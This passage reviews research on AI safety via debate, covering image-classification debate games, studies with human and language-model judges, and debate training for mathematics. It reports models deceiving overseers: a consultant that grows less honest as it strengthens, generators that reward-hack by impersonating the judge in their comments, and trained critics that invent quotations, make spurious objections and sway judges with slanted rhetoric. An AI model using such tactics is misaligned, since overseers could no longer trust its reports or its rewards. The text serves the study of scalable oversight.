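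The experimenters concluded that the opponent mostly kept a strong agent from exploiting the judge's mistakes, but didn't help the judge settle harder questions in the way the complexity theory predicts. That is still useful, because a method for supervising very capable systems must stay reliable as they get stronger. The consultant became less honest as it grew stronger, while debate stayed close to the average. Averaging is also unlikely to be available in many real cases. It works here because a random piece of a picture usually points towards the right class, but the experimenters note that random lines from a book will rarely answer a question about it.

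### Judges that learn from the debates

A frozen judge treats the cells as a random sample, although two opponents chose them. The 2026 experimenters therefore also trained judges during the game, using the true answers that Irving and colleagues had wanted to do without. They argued that the theory assumes a judge limited only by computing power, so if debate helps only a judge with correctable errors, the theory doesn't explain the benefit. At every step, the agents played their best sampled moves against the current judge, which was then adjusted towards the true label. The experimenters acknowledged that this isn't a realistic way to supervise AI, but it shows what a judge can learn to do with a debate.

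The judge learned to make very little use of the debate. When the judge could see the first agent's claim, consultancy on MNIST reached 94.4%. Debates in which each side revealed two cells at once scored between 93.3% and 94.1%, depending on the scoring rule, and debates in which the sides alternated single cells scored between 88.3% and 88.9%. On whitened Fashion-MNIST, claims in one version of the two-turn debate were 0.8 points more accurate than in consultancy, which was about the largest advantage debate showed. The judges had mostly learned to believe the claim while penalising the lies they could catch, and that penalty kept the consultant honest most of the time.

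As a check, the experimenters trained other judges on cells chosen in the same way, but didn't show them which agent had revealed each cell. This hardly changed accuracy when the judge could see the claim. When the judge couldn't see it, knowing who had revealed each cell raised accuracy from 87.0% to 92.3% in one two-turn version. But that judge may just have been working out which digit the first agent was defending, which a real supervisor would already know.

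The experimenters had no clear explanation for the weaker four-turn results, but the limited search may be part of the reason. The judges changed at every training step, so the agents could only sample moves, and in the four-turn game they considered just six cells per turn. With the frozen judge and exact play, four turns did about as well as two.

One variant exposed a problem with the original proposal's rule that both agents may give the same answer. When the second agent also had to name a class, it often agreed with the first. Neither agent could then gain or lose anything, so neither had a reason to reveal useful cells. The accuracy of judges that saw only the cells fell to about 58%, roughly what random cells would give, although the agents' claims were still right about 90% of the time. Having the second agent name its class only after all the cells were visible restored the incentive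 to reveal useful ones.

The experimenters don't rule out that larger judges or harder images would let debate outperform a single consultant. Their networks were small, and a consultant that is honest 94% of the time leaves an opponent little to correct. They advise checking whether the consultant's best strategy is deceptive before making any such comparison.

The experimenters also tested a simple form of argument by letting the agents attach a yes-or-no signal to each cell. The agents used the signals mainly to repeat the first agent's claim, and accuracy barely changed. The experimenters suspect that pictures are a poor test of whether arguments help. A judge with unlimited computing power who saw only four cells could work out every argument about those cells without help. Arguments should help most when the judge has the evidence but can't work through it.

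## Has debate helped human and language-model judges since?

Language lets debaters argue about what the evidence means, which players in the pixel games couldn't do. Most early language studies still kept an information gap, using stories of 5,000 to 8,000 words that the debaters had read and the judge hadn't. In the setup Julian Michael describes in *Empirical Progress on Debate*, the debaters defend two possible answers to a question about the story and can show the judge verified quotations. A judge who guesses is right half the time. Parrish and colleagues (2022) found that debates of one or two turns between people didn't significantly improve judges' accuracy. Michael and colleagues (2023) found that debate helped when skilled people argued, but not when GPT-4 did. Khan and colleagues (2024) then got gains with language-model debaters, both for human judges and for weaker models acting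 as judges, and more persuasive debaters made the judges more accurate. When Kenton and colleagues (2024) removed the information gap, debate no longer consistently beat letting the judge answer alone. An earlier attempt to train debaters had failed to improve judges' accuracy, but Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) improved it by training debaters through self-play, as they report in *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*.

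### Debates about images the judge can't see

The closest successor to the pixel game is *Debating for Better Reasoning* (Adhikari and Lapata, 2025), in which debaters describe an image in words instead of revealing its pixels. The study used four models that can read both images and text, and a judge that can read only text. The questions ranged from simple yes-or-no questions about pictures to college-level problems with diagrams. Two models debated a question only if they had given different answers, so each defended its own answer. The judge read each model's description of the image, then two rounds of argument. In consultancy, one model defended its answer while the judge questioned it.

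The table shows the percentage of correct answers on the disputed questions, before any discussion and after the judge's verdict.

| Model | Alone | Consultancy | Debate | Debate's lead over consultancy (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Molmo-O | 30.7 | 46.5 | 59.3 | 12.8 |
| Molmo-D | 37.7 | 51.7 | 58.7 | 7.0 |
| LLaVA-OneVision | 45.2 | 55.3 | 58.6 | 3.3 |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 55.0 | 59.9 | 60.5 | 0.6 |

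Debate beat consultancy for every model, but its lead shrank from 12.8 points for the weakest model to 0.6 for the strongest. Much of the lead probably comes from giving the judge a second answer to choose from. When Molmo-O is the only adviser, the judge usually hears a case for a wrong answer, whereas in a debate the other model often supplies the right one. Qwen2.5-VL was already right more often than the others, so adding an opponent helped very little.

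The judge was weaker than the debaters only in that it could not process images. It had 32 billion parameters, a rough measure of a model's size, while each debater had about 7 billion. All its information about the image came from the debaters, and it had no equivalent of the pixels revealed to the judge in the 2018 experiment, which were certain to be genuine.

### Human judges who start out wrong

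Irving and colleagues worried in 2018 that people believe what they want to hear. Psychologists call this *belief bias*, the tendency to judge an argument by one's existing beliefs instead of its logic. Debate is vulnerable to it because a debate follows a single line of argument. If Alice opens with a falsehood that the judge already believes, Bob's reply may depend on a premise that both debaters accept but the judge doesn't. Irving and colleagues suggested remedies including majority votes, giving better judges more weight, training judges, and identifying the questions that people can't judge with confidence. They also expected the best debaters to try to influence the judge's bias, which would help only if bias is easier to reduce than to amplify.

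Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, tested this with claims about COVID-19. The judges were 34 people with mainstream views about the disease and 34 sceptics, who rated whether each claim was true, both before and after hearing from the AI. In debates, two copies of GPT-4o argued for opposite verdicts over three rounds, citing sources, and the judge could question them. In consultancy, a single copy argued for a verdict chosen at random. Over 448 sessions of each kind, the judges' accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% with debate and fell from 61.4% to 60.0% with consultancy.

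Debate raised the accuracy of both mainstream and sceptical judges by about seven points. Consultancy lowered mainstream judges' accuracy from 63.4% to 55.9% but raised sceptics' accuracy from 59.3% to 64.3%. Accuracy was therefore 15.2 points higher after debate than after consultancy among mainstream judges, but only 4.7 points higher among sceptics, a difference that could be due to chance. Judges who started with the right answer kept it only about half the time when the consultant argued for the wrong one.

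Debate was better at protecting correct beliefs than at correcting confident mistakes. Among judges who were confident and right, 13.1% switched to the wrong answer after a debate, compared with 26.7% after consultancy. Among those who were confident and wrong, a third corrected themselves after a debate and 41.9% after consultancy, although that difference could also be chance.

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) used ten scientific and technological topics that few people know much about. Participants first chose which of two general statements they believed, for example about whether supersonic aircraft had ever existed. They then chose between two more specific statements, for example about whether American policy in the 1970s had restricted an existing supersonic market or only funded exploratory research.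 After reading a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, they chose again. The five experiments had 507 participants in total, with 92 in this basic version of debate and 80 in consultancy.

With debate, accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%, as 19 of the 92 judges switched to the true statement and 4 switched away from it. With consultancy, accuracy fell from 51.3% to 48.8%, yet the judges' average confidence rose from 57 to 73 out of 100. The nine-point gap between the two groups' final scores could be chance in samples this small, but the difference in how much their accuracy changed is harder to explain that way.

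People who held the false general belief improved most, from 20.0% to 44.4% accuracy. Argument could sway them despite their beliefs, but they still scored below the 50% expected from guessing. Even the overall figure of 57.6% isn't clearly better than guessing, given the number of judges.

Some of the remedies from 2018 looked useful. When Carro and colleagues afterwards grouped judges of the same debate into threes, the majority was right 62.5% of the time, or 65.3% when votes were weighted by confidence. Group discussion after the debate added nothing. Confidence also helped to identify reliable verdicts, since those that judges rated at 85 or above were right 75% of the time, but only about a quarter were rated that high. But debaters can deliberately exploit judges' biases. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) found that slanted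 rhetoric moved the verdicts of 369 participants by an average of 8.6 points towards the side using it.

Carro and colleagues gave the same debates to language models, with mixed results. GPT-5.2 improved from 84.8% to 90.4%, but Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, a drop just short of statistical significance. Gemma 3 4B, a much smaller model, fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. Carro and colleagues point out that most models probably knew the facts already and so had little to gain, while the smallest may have been too weak to evaluate the arguments.

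### When a model judge benefits

Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, tried to define more exactly when debate helps. Their judge is given the whole problem, either a programming task or a visual logic puzzle, and a solution from a stronger model, the proposer. Another copy of the stronger model, the critic, accepts or disputes the solution and gives reasons. After two rounds of rebuttals, the judge decides whether the solution is correct.

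They scored judges with macro-F1, which gives equal weight to recognising correct and incorrect solutions. With plain accuracy, a judge that approves everything can score well if most of the solutions are correct. On macro-F1, debate beat consultancy by 7 to 16 points in three of five pairings of debater and judge, and made no measurable difference in the other two. The gain came mostly from rejecting wrong solutions, which judges in those three pairings approved 7 to 10 percentage points less often with debate than with consultancy. They rejected correct solutions about as often under both methods.

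Elasky and colleagues propose that debate helps if the critic is better than the judge at telling correct solutions from incorrect ones, and if the judge checks the criticism. In all five pairings the stronger model was better at checking solutions than at producing them, but in the unsuccessful pairings the judge could classify solutions about as well without the stronger model's help.

Elasky and colleagues reviewed transcripts that ended in correct verdicts to see whether judges had checked the criticism. In the successful pairings, judges worked through the solution themselves in 78% to 100% of cases. One unsuccessful judge, gpt-oss-20B, did so in 67% to 82% of cases without a critic but only 16% to 31% with one, when it mostly summarised what the critic had said. The study can't separate the effects of the two parts of the condition, because both held in all three successful pairings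 and failed in both unsuccessful ones. The successful pairings also used the most capable models.

Even the successful judges may have relied heavily on the critic's opinion, since their scores ended up within three points of the critic's. In a June update, *When does debate help a weak judge?* (2026), Elasky and colleagues suspected that judges were largely rubber-stamping the critic's opinion. For one successful pairing, the judge's recall, the share of cases it identifies correctly, was 0.875 when the critic was right and 0.466 when the critic was wrong. Some of that drop is expected, because the questions a critic gets wrong are probably harder.

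Rebuttals added no measurable benefit. In the successful pairings, judges who saw only the solution and the critic's opening statement reached the same verdict as judges who saw the full debate 94% to 99% of the time.

The update added mathematics problems and reported gains in five of eight combinations of subject and model pairing. One of the new gains was on mathematics, where the judge gpt-oss-20B scored 0.746 with debate and 0.682 with consultancy. It scored 0.750 when it saw only the solution, so the consultant's arguments had lowered its score and debate only avoided that loss. The opponent's main contribution in the 2026 image experiments was similar.

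A reader of the update objected that a critic who is free to agree isn't an opponent, so the setup is closer to a grader with an assistant than to debate. The reader also suspected that macro-F1 favoured debate. Elasky and colleagues accepted the first point. In response to the second, they reported plain accuracy, which also favoured debate and rose by 10.8, 10.9 and 7.6 points in the three original successes.

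### Training models to debate

The critics in those tests had no training to win, which the 2018 proposal calls for, so they had never learned to exploit the judge. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, ran such training at Google DeepMind. The debaters were a version of Gemini 2.5 Flash, and the judge was the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which stayed frozen throughout. The problems resembled those in the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a competition for school students. Each debate went as follows:

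1. The generator writes a solution that ends in a final answer.
2. The critic reads the solution and writes a critique.
3. The judge reads both and votes eight times on whether the final answer is correct.
4. The generator's reward is the share of votes in its favour, and the critic receives the rest. If six votes favour the generator, it gets 0.75 and the critic gets 0.25.
5. Training adjusts the model to earn more reward. The same model plays both roles, so it learns to solve problems and to criticise solutions together.

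During debate training, the researchers used the true answers only to measure progress. For comparison, they trained the same model without a critic, rewarding solutions the judge approved. They also trained it directly on the true answers, as a rough upper limit. Accuracy on new problems peaked at 74.7% with debate, 72.6% without a critic and 77.3% with true answers, so debate closed about 45% of the gap between the other two methods. The judge alone solved only 66.7% of the problems.

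The larger difference appeared after accuracy peaked. Without a critic, the generator's reward kept rising while its accuracy fell, a failure called *reward hacking*. The generator had learned to write comments that impersonated the judge or a critic, and about 90% of its solutions contained them by 30% of the way through training. The judge's written evaluations shrank from 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial. With debate, the judge's verdicts stayed reliable for much longer, and the generator's accuracy held near its peak. Staying near the peak matters because developers who lack the true answers wouldn't know when to stop training.

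Slower learning may explain part of the delay. Kenton and colleagues cut the learning rate to a quarter for debate and used only half of each training batch to train the model to write solutions. It therefore had less opportunity to learn either tricks or mathematics, though it still reached a higher peak.

In another experiment, the researchers weakened the judge by turning off its step-by-step reasoning and limiting its verdicts to fewer than fifty words. Without a critic, reward hacking then started sooner. Adding a critic helped, and letting the generator rebut the critique helped more, raising accuracy almost to the level of ordinary debate with the stronger judge. Rebuttals had made no difference with the stronger judge, as in Elasky and colleagues' tests. They may be worth adding mainly when the judge can't solve the problem alone.

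Training led the debaters to disregard their instructions. Generators told to give wrong answers soon stopped doing so and became about as accurate as the others. Critics told to confirm correct solutions rarely did so by the end of training, because they earned reward only when the judge rejected the solution. Facing the weakened judge, they invented quotations and accused the generator of misreading the question. Kenton and colleagues also had to impose word limits on critics, who otherwise won almost every debate by writing at length. They think debaters will exploit the judge unless something restrains them, but acknowledge that a short critique may leave too little room to explain a subtle error.

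Convincing the judge of the truth was itself difficult to learn. In a side experiment, Kenton and colleagues used the true answers to train critics, which learned to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones reasonably well. When rewarded for persuading the judge of the right verdict, however, the critics improved only slowly, possibly because the judge was too inconsistent or too hard to sway. Whether lies are easier to refute than to tell, as Irving and colleagues hoped, therefore depends on the judge as well as the debaters.

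At about the same time, Wells and colleagues (2026) trained debaters on easier mathematics problems. They also found that solutions became more accurate, but their critics learned to exploit the judge with spurious objections.
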